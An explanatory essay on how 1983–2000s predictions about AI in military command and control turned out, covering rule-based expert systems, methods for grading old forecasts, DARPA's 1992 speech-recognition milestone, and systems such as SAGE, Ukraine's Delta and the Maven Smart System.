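# How old predictions about AI in military command and control turned out

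## What command and control is, and what AI meant in 1983

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing military forces: gathering information, deciding what the forces should do, giving orders and tracking the results. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work since the 1950s. From 1983 to the late 2000s, research agencies, expert panels, officers, strategists and critics predicted how much of the rest machines would take over, and many gave a year. Most of those years have passed. The meaning of these predictions depends on how one divides up a commander's work and on what "artificial intelligence" meant in 1983, when the term had a much narrower meaning than it does now.

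### The work of command

American joint doctrine, as reproduced in MyNavy HR's *Definition of Joint Matters*, defines command and control (C2) as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces under that commander. Under this definition, C2 functions are carried out through an arrangement of people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. NATO's definition is similar, though according to *Mapping of C2* (2020), a survey by NATO C2COE, the alliance's C2 centre, it appeared in a glossary of communications terms and not in doctrine. In these definitions authority belongs to a person, but the commander can divide the functions among any mix of people and machines, so a computer may do most of the work without holding any authority.

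Analysts divide these functions differently. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists five steps in battle management, the 1980s name for computer help with command during a fight: alert the commander to a problem, generate options, evaluate them, carry out the preferred one, and monitor the results. Three changes turn these five steps into six functions. Alerting splits in two, because combining sensor reports and identifying what they show are separate problems. Generating and evaluating options become one function. Carrying out the preferred option splits into choosing it, which takes authority, and issuing the orders, which is mostly labour.

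Suppose a carrier battle group's radar plane detects a dozen aircraft 300 kilometres from the group, which consists of an aircraft carrier and its escorting cruisers and destroyers. At 900 kilometres an hour, the aircraft would reach the carrier in twenty minutes, and they can launch missiles well before that.

| Function | What it covers | In the air raid |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and combine information | Bringing reports from many sensors and units into one picture | The radar plane, the ships' radars and the radio-listening gear all report contacts, and the staff work out which reports describe the same aircraft |
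| Identify targets | Deciding what each object is and whose it is | The staff separate the bombers from an airliner and from the group's own returning patrol |
| Propose courses of action | Drawing up candidate plans and comparing their likely results | Send the airborne fighters at once, hold them until more can launch, or rely on the ships' missiles |
| Choose | Picking one plan, on someone's authority | The commander sends the fighters and keeps the missiles for whatever gets through |
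| Issue orders | Turning the choice into instructions for each unit | Each pair of fighters gets a heading, a height and a target, and each ship a sector |
| Monitor | Comparing events with the plan and starting again where they differ | Four contacts turn north, and the staff ask whether they are decoys |

A course of action, here and in military usage generally, is one candidate plan put before a commander for choice.

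The person who chooses need not be the most senior. Ferranti (1981), in *Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment Problem*, a thesis at the US Navy's postgraduate school, described a change to the captain's traditional role as final fighting authority. During the Vietnam War, the Navy began allowing a Tactical Action Officer with roughly six weeks of special training to release weapons while the captain was away. Delegating to a machine is a bigger step, and it comes in degrees. In decision support, software informs or proposes while a person decides, whereas in an automated decision, the machine carries out a choice that no person has approved.

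### What computers already did

The US Air Force's SAGE network (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) went into service in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to huge vacuum-tube computers, which merged them into tracks and displayed them on screens. Operators selected a track with a light gun, tried to identify it, and assigned a fighter or a missile. The computer then calculated the interception course and could send steering signals to a fighter's autopilot. So a machine was already combining reports, passing on orders and following the results 25 years before the forecasts of 1983. It also proposed actions in the narrow sense of calculating interception courses, but officers still chose what to do.

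The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which dated from the 1960s, served a higher level of command. *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) describes it as a confederation of data and communications links for the national leadership in wartime, with computers that the Air Force was by then preparing to replace. It moved and stored information. DARPA's planners wrote in 1983 that computers had already replaced human operators in routine tasks, including surveillance, monitoring and recording. They said that WWMCCS and the intelligence systems supplied data that helped with alerting and generating options, but that no existing system directly aided the thinking involved in producing options, judging uncertainty and reconciling conflicting goals.

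### The expert system

They proposed to put expert systems there, which are programs that reason with if-then rules their builders write by hand after questioning human specialists. AI in 1983 also included machine vision, speech recognition and the understanding of written language, and DARPA wanted commanders to be able to talk to their computers. Unlike the AI models of 2026, an expert system did not learn from large bodies of data, and it could only reach conclusions that someone had already written into its rules.

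Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a US government survey prepared for NASA, traced the idea to research in the 1970s. Researchers had found that clever searching could not solve practical problems, because the number of possibilities grew too quickly, and that knowledge of the particular field often mattered more. Gevarter cited the view of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the approach, that an expert system's performance depends mainly on the size and quality of its knowledge. Anyone who accepted that could also believe that progress depended largely on writing more and better rules.

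Here are three rules for the air raid, invented for illustration. The number after each rule is the expert's confidence in it, on a scale up to 1.

1. If an aircraft sends no identification signal and is off every airline route, then it is hostile (0.7).
2. If an aircraft is hostile and is flying towards the carrier, then it threatens the carrier (0.9).
3. If an aircraft threatens the carrier and fighters are within reach, then propose sending the nearest pair.

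The program has three parts. The knowledge base contains the rules. The working memory contains the current facts, for instance that contact 7 is silent, off the airline routes and closing. The inference engine compares the two and applies, or "fires", any rule whose conditions the facts satisfy. Contact 7 satisfies rule 1, so the engine adds the fact that contact 7 is hostile, with confidence 0.7. That was the missing condition of rule 2, so rule 2 fires too. Its conclusion cannot be more certain than the facts it depends on, so the engine multiplies the rule's confidence, 0.9, by 0.7 and records a threat with confidence 0.63. Rule 3 then puts a proposal on the commander's screen. Reasoning from data to conclusions is called forward chaining. A program can also start from a conclusion and look for facts that would support it.

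Suppose a fourth rule, about radio emissions, also points to "hostile", with a confidence of 0.5. The usual formula for combining two confidences *a* and *b* in the same conclusion was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), which here gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. It came from MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections. The confidences were the specialists' own estimates of how far to trust each rule, and nobody had counted how often the rules came out true.

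The US Navy had a working example in STAMMER2, a program from a Navy laboratory in San Diego that took in radar contacts and messages and tried to identify each ship. Under one of the rules that Ferranti reprinted, a weak radar return at close range, more than 50 miles from land, is a submarine, with confidence 0.35. Under another, a contact is probably a merchant ship, with confidence 0.45, if no known warship could have reached its position. Naval data were harder to handle than the data in a medical consultation, because reports arrive late and contradict each other. Bechtel (1981) explains in *STAMMER2* that the program dealt with this by keeping a partly satisfied rule waiting until the remaining facts came in, and by recalculating confidences on each request so that a new report could overturn an old conclusion.

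### Why rules suited command, and what they cost

DARPA called the technology most appropriate for command and control operations, situation assessment and high-level planning. Gevarter, who thought the uses of expert systems "virtually limitless", had listed command and control among them the year before. Part of the attraction was that an officer could read the rules and object to a figure such as 0.35 if it seemed too high. An expert system states each rule separately, in something close to English, instead of mixing the knowledge with the instructions for using it as an ordinary program does.

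The program could also explain its conclusions by printing the rules and facts behind them. Ferranti tested this with eight Navy and Air Force officers, who worked through a simulated scenario with STAMMER2 and then filled in a questionnaire. They rated its usefulness 7.75 out of 10 on average. They said the explanations contained a good deal of clutter, but Ferranti found that the explanations markedly improved their grasp of the scenario and suggested using them for training too. This is thin evidence, because the scores are opinions and, as Ferranti conceded, the trial had no measure of operational effectiveness and could not settle whether such a system would help in a real military setting. A more telling result was that the officers marked a position where two bearing lines to an unseen transmitter crossed, while STAMMER2 had no rule for doing so and kept treating each bearing separately.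 Ferranti thought the rule would be fairly simple to add, and it probably was once the trial had shown it was missing.

The advantage DARPA stressed most was the ability to add rules. Its plan describes a radar, used in a recent conflict, that was supposed to follow any aircraft. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. The fix was logically simple but took several days, because engineers had to recreate the situation at home, program and test a solution, and fly the new software out. DARPA argued that adapting the radar would have been much easier if its knowledge had been in rules. That is fair for the programming, but somebody would still have had to diagnose the trick and test the new rule against everything else the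 radar did.

Writing the rules was also slow. Gevarter cited Richard Duda, another builder of such systems, who estimated that most had hundreds of rules, usually gathered over weeks or months of interviews with experts. DARPA agreed that getting experts' knowledge into a form the computer could use was the slowest part of the work. Its planners put the average existing system at 2,000 rules, well above Duda's figure, and estimated that a battle management system for a carrier group would need about 20,000. At 500 rules every three months, a team would need ten years to gather that many.

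The rules also rely on many facts that no officer would think to mention. *Representation of Tactical Knowledge Shared by Expert Systems* (Dillard, 1983), a Navy laboratory report dated the same month as DARPA's plan, includes sample entries stating that Panama is a nation and that the Panama Canal is part of it. The report also breaks a short message about a noon launch to find and attack a submarine into four linked planned events: a launch, a search, a locating and an attack.

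Optimists replied with evidence from chess. Gevarter reported that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, had found that some 30 rules were enough for expert play in the ending of king and knight against king and rook, which has about two million positions, and that the number of rules needed grew slowly as the problem became more complex. If war was like that, 20,000 rules might cover much of it. But in war, unlike chess, an opponent can introduce new kinds of weapons.

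The builders gave more cautious advice on choosing a task. Duda wanted a well-bounded field and a human expert who performs well in it and can explain how. Randall Davis of MIT looked for tasks that take an expert between a few minutes and a few hours and need no common sense. Sorting radar contacts fits that description fairly well, and much better than proposing courses of action against an enemy who is trying to do something unexpected. Few officers serving in 1983 had ever defended a carrier against a massed air raid, so many of the rules would have had to come from exercises and doctrine. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a further difficulty. Systems like MYCIN were sharply focused on a single task, and the knowledge written into them often did not include its own limitations.

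### Why the forecasts came when they did

Forecasts multiplied in 1982 and 1983 partly because of Japan. In 1982 its trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year national effort with its own institute in Tokyo, to build highly parallel computers designed around logical inference, the operation that an expert system repeats thousands of times. Americans who had watched Japanese firms take markets in cars and memory chips expected the same in computing. Gevarter also wrote in May 1982 that expert systems, limited to academic laboratories in the 1970s, were beginning to enter commercial use, and one program was already configuring VAX computers. Military funding was growing too. President Reagan's strategic modernisation plan of 1981 gave command and communications a high priority, and by fiscal 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force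 division that bought such systems had a budget of just over $3 billion, more than double its 1979 level. DARPA's plan, dated 28 October 1983, drew on all of these developments and set target years for what its machines would be able to do.

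## How an old forecast can be graded fairly

One of those target years was for speech recognition. By fiscal 1992, which ended on 30 September of that year, DARPA planned to have a computer that could recognise sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and natural grammar, in moderate noise and with the speaker under little stress. Commanders would use it to talk to the battle management system. Whether this came true depends on whether the machine only had to work in a laboratory, had to be something a navy could buy, or had to be in daily use aboard ship. It also depends on how many words the machine could get wrong, and DARPA gave no figure. Most old forecasts leave gaps like these. It is safer to fill them before looking at what happened, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the reading that gives the expected verdict.

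### What the forecaster claimed

Capability is whether a machine can do a task, and adoption is whether armed forces routinely use it for that task. STAMMER2, the Navy's ship-identification program, showed a capability in Ferranti's simulated trial, but adoption would have meant crews relying on it at sea. Adoption depends on budgets, law and trust as well as technology, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. A grader should judge the forecast on whichever one it predicted. For example, "Computers will be able to plan an air strike" is a claim about capability, while "Staffs will plan air strikes by computer" is about adoption.

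Authors also wrote for different purposes. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort these predictions into four types. Timelines give a date for some achievement. Scenarios describe what follows if certain conditions hold. Plans claim that carrying out a particular programme will achieve its goal. Issues and metastatements are claims about obstacles or about the whole field, including arguments that something is impossible.

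DARPA's speech milestone is a plan with a date attached. It should be graded, but it is weak evidence of what the agency's staff privately expected, because the document containing it was meant to win support for a programme estimated to cost about $600 million over its first five years. A reader who commented on the post by Armstrong and colleagues made a similar point about the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The reader thought the proposal looked like an industrial project estimate and should be compared with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's Fifth Generation.

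Missing a legislated goal counts against someone's foresight only if that person predicted it would be met. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, the US Congress set a goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Lawmakers can set such a goal to push the services to move faster, without believing that the services will meet it.

Some forecasts depend on a condition. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, graded 81 statements from the 1990s about technology around 2020. Where a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well enough, they graded the statement as a claim that it would be available. That seems fair for this sort of condition, because whether the research would go well is most of what a reader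 wanted to know. It would be unfair if the condition was a war or a vote in Congress that never came. Such a forecast is untested, provided that its author stated the condition at the time. DARPA left its budgets for fiscal 1987 and 1988 dependent on progress, so a collapse in funding might have excused a missed milestone, but its speech research was still running in 1992.

A forecast is graded right if every main part came true by the deadline, partly right if only some did, wrong if none did, and ungradable if it has no date, its wording fits almost any outcome, or its condition was never met. The deadline is the last day of the final year the forecast covers, so "within ten years", written in 1984, means the end of 1994. A second grade shows whether the forecast had come true by December 2026, regardless of its deadline. A forecast that was wrong at its deadline but has since come true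 is right but late. The record for each forecast lists the claim, the deadline, the kind of reasoning, the grade at the deadline and the grade in 2026.

### Three published rules

Studies that grade many forecasts at once have used other rules. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti summarise, Fye and coworkers counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon is the number of years between a forecast and the date it names. A forecast made in 1990 for 2020 therefore has a window from 2011 to 2029, while one made in 2018 for 2020 has about seven months on either side.

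This rule rewards forecasters who look far ahead and get the period roughly right, but it hides the direction of their errors. A forecaster whose every event arrives a quarter of the horizon late gets full marks, though anyone who bought equipment on that schedule would have bought it too early each time. The rule also counts an event that comes too early as a failure, which suits a forecast for "in 2020" better than one for "by 2020". Graders still have to decide what counts as the event.

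Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by the year it named, a system in any technologically developed country had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 8, was on sale, or was in operational use, even as an experiment. The TRL scale is a nine-step US measure of maturity, on which level 8 is a finished system proven in tests and level 9 is one proven in operations. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9 because the chance to prove a system in operations depends on politics and wars. They rejected measures of adoption because armed forces often put off fielding a technology until they need it.

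Under their rule, forecasters get credit for insight into technology, whatever governments then do with it. The rule ignores scale, since a single experimental unit in one country counts as much as equipment in every army. This matters more for command than for guns, because testers can learn most of what they need about a gun on a firing range, whereas a program that proposes courses of action is really tested only against an enemy who is trying to mislead it. The rule is too strict for laboratory results, because a research program may do everything a forecaster promised and still be well short of level 8.

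They combined this rule with partial credit because needs change over decades. If a forecast predicted two functions for a technology, and the technology has only one because nobody wants the other any more, a score of zero seems harsh. Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with "half true" at 0.5 and "mostly true" at 0.75 to 0.80.

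Partial credit hides which part of a forecast came true. A battle management system that tracks forces but cannot propose plans might get 0.5, and so might one that does the reverse. Likewise, an average of 0.5 over ten forecasts could mean ten partly right forecasts, or five right and five wrong. The assessors also disagreed. Of the eight who marked the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. The mean is 0.84, but Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark instead, giving special weight to the best-informed assessors and to clear published evidence. The grades right, partly right and wrong are a cruder version of this scale, and they work only if the grader also says which part failed.

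### The speech milestone of 1992

DARPA's plan came out in 1983 and the milestone fell in 1992, so the horizon is nine years. A margin of 30 per cent is 2.7 years either side of the milestone, so the window runs from roughly spring 1989 to September 1994. If the horizon is instead counted to the day, from 28 October 1983 to 30 September 1992, it is 8.9 years and the window runs from January 1990 to about June 1995.

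Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the machine's output divided by the number of words spoken. One test sentence was "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications". If the machine produced "List all cruises and fleet identifications", it would have made two errors in seven words, one wrong word and one missing word, for an error rate of 29 per cent.

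That sentence comes from a set of naval database queries, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, that research groups used to compare their systems in the late 1980s. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports that the lowest error rate for speakers new to the machine fell from about 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent in roughly four years. But the queries followed a simple grammar that left the machine about 60 words to choose from at each point. Without the grammar, when any word could follow any other, the lowest error rate was 17 per cent.

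The groups then moved to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which are natural English but not the kind officers speak on watch. The US standards institute NIST scored the results. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) describes a trial held within DARPA's fiscal year. The groups had so little time to prepare that Pallett warned against taking the scores as the state of the art. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) covers a proper test, whose results came in about eight weeks after the fiscal year ended. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) reports another test a year later. All the figures below are for speakers whose speech was not used to train the systems.

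| Test | Vocabulary | Best word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval queries, 1991 | 1,000 words | 3.6% | Lippmann |
| Newspaper sentences, February 1992 | 5,000 words | 17% | Pallett |
| The same | 20,000 words | 33–38% | Pallett |
| Newspaper sentences, November 1992 | 5,000 words | 5.3% | Pallett and colleagues |
| The same | 20,000 words | 15.2% | Pallett and colleagues |
| Newspaper sentences, late 1993 | 5,000 words | 4.9% | Pallett and colleagues |
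| The same | 64,000 words | 11.7% | Pallett and colleagues |
| Business news read in an office, 1995 | 65,000 words | 6.6%, or about 24% with a cheap microphone | Lippmann |

None of these tests used a vocabulary of exactly 10,000 words, but the groups tried one smaller and one larger in November 1992, so the error rate at DARPA's deadline was probably near 10 per cent. The grade depends on whether that is good enough. DARPA had asked for at least 95 per cent accuracy on a related goal, software that would pick the key events out of written messages. If speech recognition had to meet the same standard, the machines missed it throughout the window, since even in late 1993 they only just reached it with a 5,000-word vocabulary. If one word in ten could be wrong, they met the standard at about the deadline or in the following year. An officer dictating orders might not accept either error rate,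 because errors spread across sentences. In the February trial, at 17 per cent word error, more than three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one mistake.

Noise was the bigger problem. Most of the newspaper scores come from people reading aloud in quiet rooms into noise-cancelling headsets. With other microphones, the best November 1992 error rate on 5,000 words rose from 5.3 to 17.7 per cent. A year later, SRI International tried two noisy rooms. Its error rate was 8.5 per cent with a desk microphone in a computer laboratory, but in a room full of package-sorting machinery it was 17.4 per cent with one microphone and 28.8 per cent with another. Free speech was also harder than reading. A system from BBN, another contractor, got 14.2 per cent of words wrong when people read to it and 24.7 per cent when journalists dictated off the cuff. A version that BBN adapted for dictation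 still got 19.1 per cent wrong.

The milestone was partly right as a laboratory result. By about the deadline, machines recognised whole sentences from strangers, with natural grammar and roughly the right vocabulary, but not dependably in moderate noise. That is four features out of five, or 0.8 under partial credit. The milestone also passes the 30 per cent rule if the grader accepts an error rate of about 10 per cent and counts the computer laboratory as moderately noisy. It would fail Kott and Perconti's rule for finished systems.

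The milestone was wrong if it is judged as a forecast of equipment for a command post. The test systems were research programs that worked through recordings over several weeks, while DARPA's goal was real-time speech input. In 1993 the organisers allowed an easier 5,000-word test because some groups found that 20,000-word systems took too long to run. As late as 1997, Lippmann wrote that commercial recognisers had succeeded only in a few constrained applications.

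DARPA wrote only that success would lead to the deployment of new military systems. It gave no date, so that claim cannot be graded. A grader who went further and read the milestone as a forecast of routine use would have to mark it wrong too.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory machine recognises any speaker's sentences from 10,000 words, in natural grammar and moderate noise | 30 September 1992 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Right |
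| Command-post equipment does the same | 30 September 1992 | Scaling up a demonstration | Wrong | Right but late |
| Staffs use it routinely | None given | None given | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |

The laboratory row is the fairest to DARPA, because the plan listed the milestone as an objective for a research programme. The grades for 2026 are easy to assign, since ordinary phones now transcribe strangers' speech in noisy places and anyone can buy the software.

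### Six kinds of reasoning

A grader who wants to find out which arguments worked has to sort the forecasts by argument first. Armstrong and colleagues list six methods behind AI predictions: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. A causal model calculates the result from known causes, as in physics, while a non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Taking the outside view means grouping a case with similar ones and predicting that it will go the same way.

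The list needs some changes for military command. Causal models are left out because nobody had a theory of command from which to calculate a date. Expert and non-expert judgement become one category because officers knew command and engineers knew computers, so each was an expert in half the subject. Philosophical arguments include only claims about technical limits, and the outside view becomes an appeal to organisations and history. Arguments from scaling up a demonstration and from military need are added because both were common in defence planning.

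The table gives an invented example of each kind, using a question unrelated to command, which is when a naval port will unload ships without crane drivers.

| Kind of reasoning | The argument | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | A quantity has grown at a steady rate and will go on growing | Containers moved per driver have doubled every eight years, so in 24 years one driver will do the work of eight |
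| Scaling up a demonstration | It works on a small scale, and a known amount of extra effort will make it work on a large one | One driverless crane ran for a week, so with ten times the computing power a whole port could run that way by 2035 |
| Expert judgement | People who know the field name a year | Forty port engineers answer a questionnaire, and their median answer is 2040 |
| Technical limits | Some feature of the task defeats the machine | Cameras cannot see a twisted cable in fog, so drivers will stay |
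| Military need | The forces cannot do without it, so they will get it | A ship in port for more than six hours will be sunk, and only machines can unload one that fast |
| Organisations and history | Earlier changes of this sort went a certain way | The last two changes in cargo handling took 25 years to spread, so this one will too |

Many forecasts combine several kinds of argument, and the argument to record is the one the date depends on. DARPA's 1992 date for a 10,000-word speech recogniser depended on a planned series of demonstrations, from 100 words for a known speaker in fiscal 1986 to 1,000 in 1988 and 10,000 for any speaker in 1992, with new parallel computers supplying the necessary speed. The trend in conventional computers could not have produced that date. DARPA estimated that the recogniser would need about 20 billion instructions per second, at least 500 times the 30 to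 40 million that the most powerful conventional machines managed. It expected faster circuits to speed those machines up by only 20 to 30 per cent a year, or between five and eleven times over nine years. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA argued from military need, for instance that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would depend almost entirely on automation.

### How a grader can go wrong

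Hindsight is the best-known danger. Armstrong and colleagues, citing the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, warn that people come to see past events as inevitable and even misremember their own failed predictions as correct. They advise using only what the author wrote at the time and ignoring later clarifications. Applying this to the Dartmouth proposal, which predicted that ten people would make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, they found little overconfidence in its tone. They concluded that nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for saying that a computer could not do these things. A forecast can fail badly and still have been sensible when it was written, so its outcome and its reasoning need separate grades. Verdicts also go out of date, which is the main reason for grading each forecast twice. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that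 nobody had yet completed the tasks in the proposal, whereas the AI models of 2026 hold conversations and prove mathematical theorems.

Grading can also be skewed because people remember the forecasts that came out spectacularly right or wrong. In 2014, the press widely praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but Kott and Perconti knew of no count of the hits and misses. The remedy is to grade every dated claim in a document, including the dull ones, but this favours writers who name years. Kott and Perconti left out a 1992 assessment by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich that they considered prescient, because it gave no time horizon.

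Vague wording gives the grader too much freedom. Kott and Perconti dropped phrases such as "growing role of information", but the assessors still had to guess what the forecaster meant by the statements that were kept, and may have guessed differently. DARPA's speech milestone specified a vocabulary size, but its vision milestone for the same year was to "perform reconnaissance in a dynamically changing environment", which a generous grader could pass and a strict one fail on the same evidence. A fair grader uses the reading that a contemporary would have taken, and marks the forecast as impossible to grade if two such readings lead to opposite verdicts.

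The hardest failure to see is a technology that nobody forecast. If experts make ten forecasts and eight come true, while 20 important changes take place in the field, their accuracy is 80 per cent, but they foresaw only eight of the 20 changes, or 40 per cent. Grading old documents line by line measures only the first figure. To estimate the second, one has to start with the command systems that armed forces were using in 2026 and look for people who predicted each one.

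## Which automated command systems came into use by 2026

The United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. The software merges intelligence from many sources onto one map and helps staffs find targets and order strikes. Ukraine has used its own battle management system, Delta, against Russia since 2022. The US Army is testing a newer system called Next Generation Command and Control, and since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials in which software and human staffs work on the same planning problems. Machines now do much of the information gathering and target finding and propose a growing share of the options, but people still choose which to take.

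The table gives separate dates for capability and adoption. The first convincing demonstration is the earliest public occasion when a machine did a job on realistic material in front of people who do that job professionally. First routine use is when units began to rely on the machine in ordinary operations. Proposing has two rows because picking a weapon for one target is much easier than planning an operation.

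| Function | First convincing demonstration | First routine use | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and combine information | 1953 for aircraft (trial radar network on Cape Cod); 1997 for ground vehicles (Force XXI) | 1958 for aircraft (SAGE); 2003 for friendly vehicles (Iraq); by 2024 for many kinds of source (Maven) | Routine in US commands and throughout Ukraine's forces |
| Identify targets | 2017–18, on drone video (Project Maven) | By 2024 (Maven) | Routine, with people checking the machine's labels |
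| Propose a weapon for one target | 2023–24 (US Army exercises with Maven) | Between 2024 and 2026 | Routine in Maven |
| Propose a whole course of action | 2025 (Air Force trials) | None | Experimental |
| Choose | None for a staff's decisions | None | People choose, except in some defences against incoming missiles |
| Issue orders | 1950s, steering signals to fighters | 1958 (SAGE) | Routine for single strikes; people still answer for the orders in larger operations |
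| Monitor | 1953 for aircraft; 1997 for ground vehicles | 1958; 2003 | Routine for positions and recorded hits; people judge whether the plan is still working |

The earliest automated command systems were all for air defence, so a 1983 forecast deserves credit only for predicting capabilities that SAGE lacked, such as handling ground forces, combining different kinds of sources or finding a hidden enemy.

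### Shared maps

Ground vehicles are harder to track than aircraft. Radar can detect aircraft against an empty sky, and there are seldom more than a few hundred, whereas an army has thousands of vehicles in woods and streets. In the 1990s the US Army's Force XXI programme put computers in its vehicles that reported their own satellite-navigation positions and displayed those of the others. In March 1997 the Army tested the equipment with a brigade in mock battles at Fort Irwin, California. The network worked well enough to show the idea was sound, but the results did not settle whether the brigade fought better with it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units carried a satellite-linked version, Blue Force Tracker, which let drivers and generals see where friendly vehicles were without asking by radio.

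Command Post of the Future, which began as a DARPA project in the late 1990s, did something similar for headquarters. It let commanders in different places share a map, draw on it and discuss it. The 1st Cavalry Division used it in Baghdad from 2004, and the Army later adopted it widely. Neither system proposed what to do, and both improved users' knowledge of their own side far more than their knowledge of the enemy, since enemy symbols mostly appeared when a soldier typed in a sighting.

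Ukraine's Delta is a shared map that gives its users a much better view of the enemy. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that draws on a wide variety of data sources and feeds a family of applications. Soldiers can open it on a laptop, tablet or phone. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* that it helped defend Kyiv in 2022 and destroy Russian ships in the Black Sea. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and said it would become the only channel for exchanging data.

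Delta also contains software that picks out Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70 per cent accuracy for unique units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). If that means three labels in ten are wrong, someone has to catch the errors. That error rate is tolerable in a tool that shows a person where to look, but it would be dangerous in one that fires weapons.

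The same report gives 130,000 verified destroyed and damaged targets in the first two months that Delta was in use at all levels, or roughly 2,100 a day. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in 2026, puts the daily figure three times as high. Part of the rise may be due to better record-keeping. Early in 2026 Delta gained a module called Mission Control, in which drone units log their missions directly instead of filling in two paper forms, and officers from company level up to the General Staff can see the results. The Ukrainian government is at war and has every reason to publish large numbers, but they are still good evidence of routine use, because the army has abolished the paper forms and has to rely on the software.

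### Maven: from drone video to strikes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites filmed far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the scale with the commercial satellite company Maxar, which collected so many images in 2022 that one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through a single day's worth.

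The project's engineers used computer vision, which learns from labelled images, whereas an expert system relies on rules that people write. People mark the trucks, launchers and buildings in a large collection of images. The program then labels the images itself, compares its labels with the marks, and repeatedly adjusts a very large number of internal settings to reduce the errors. Collecting and labelling pictures, which many people can share, replaced interviewing experts. An officer cannot read the settings and object to one, as with an expert system's rules, so an analyst has to check the program's label against the picture afterwards and accept or reject it.

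The Maven Smart System is the platform that grew around this software. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike goes like this:

1. Video and satellite images arrive along with other intelligence. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding the system from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer vision finds a possible target and draws a yellow box around it.
3. A person checks the label and selects the target.
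4. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks them.
5. The user picks one and sends the order from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result through the sensor feeds.

These steps cover all six functions of command for a single strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that 97 per cent of the time went on assembling data and 3 per cent on analysis. Those figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but they explain why joining up the data could bring a large gain even before machines could suggest good tactics.

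The best-known measure of the gain comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Iraq cell was the most efficient in American history up to then. The true reduction in staff is probably a good deal less than a hundredfold, though still remarkable. The 2003 cell worked in a real war against people who were hiding, and the count of 20 leaves out everybody who labelled images and maintained the software.

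An anonymous intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. The combined fiftyfold speedup would apply only to targeting, not to a whole strike. If a strike takes 100 minutes, 50 to find and check the target and 50 for an aircraft to get there, making the first half fifty times faster cuts the total to 51 minutes, which is slightly less than twice as fast. Speeding up targeting further could save at most one more minute.

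In the Iran war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS says was ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures show that Maven was used heavily in a major war. They don't show how many of the targets were the right ones, or how much of the pace came from Maven and how much from the number of aircraft and bombs available and from target lists that staffs had drawn up in advance.

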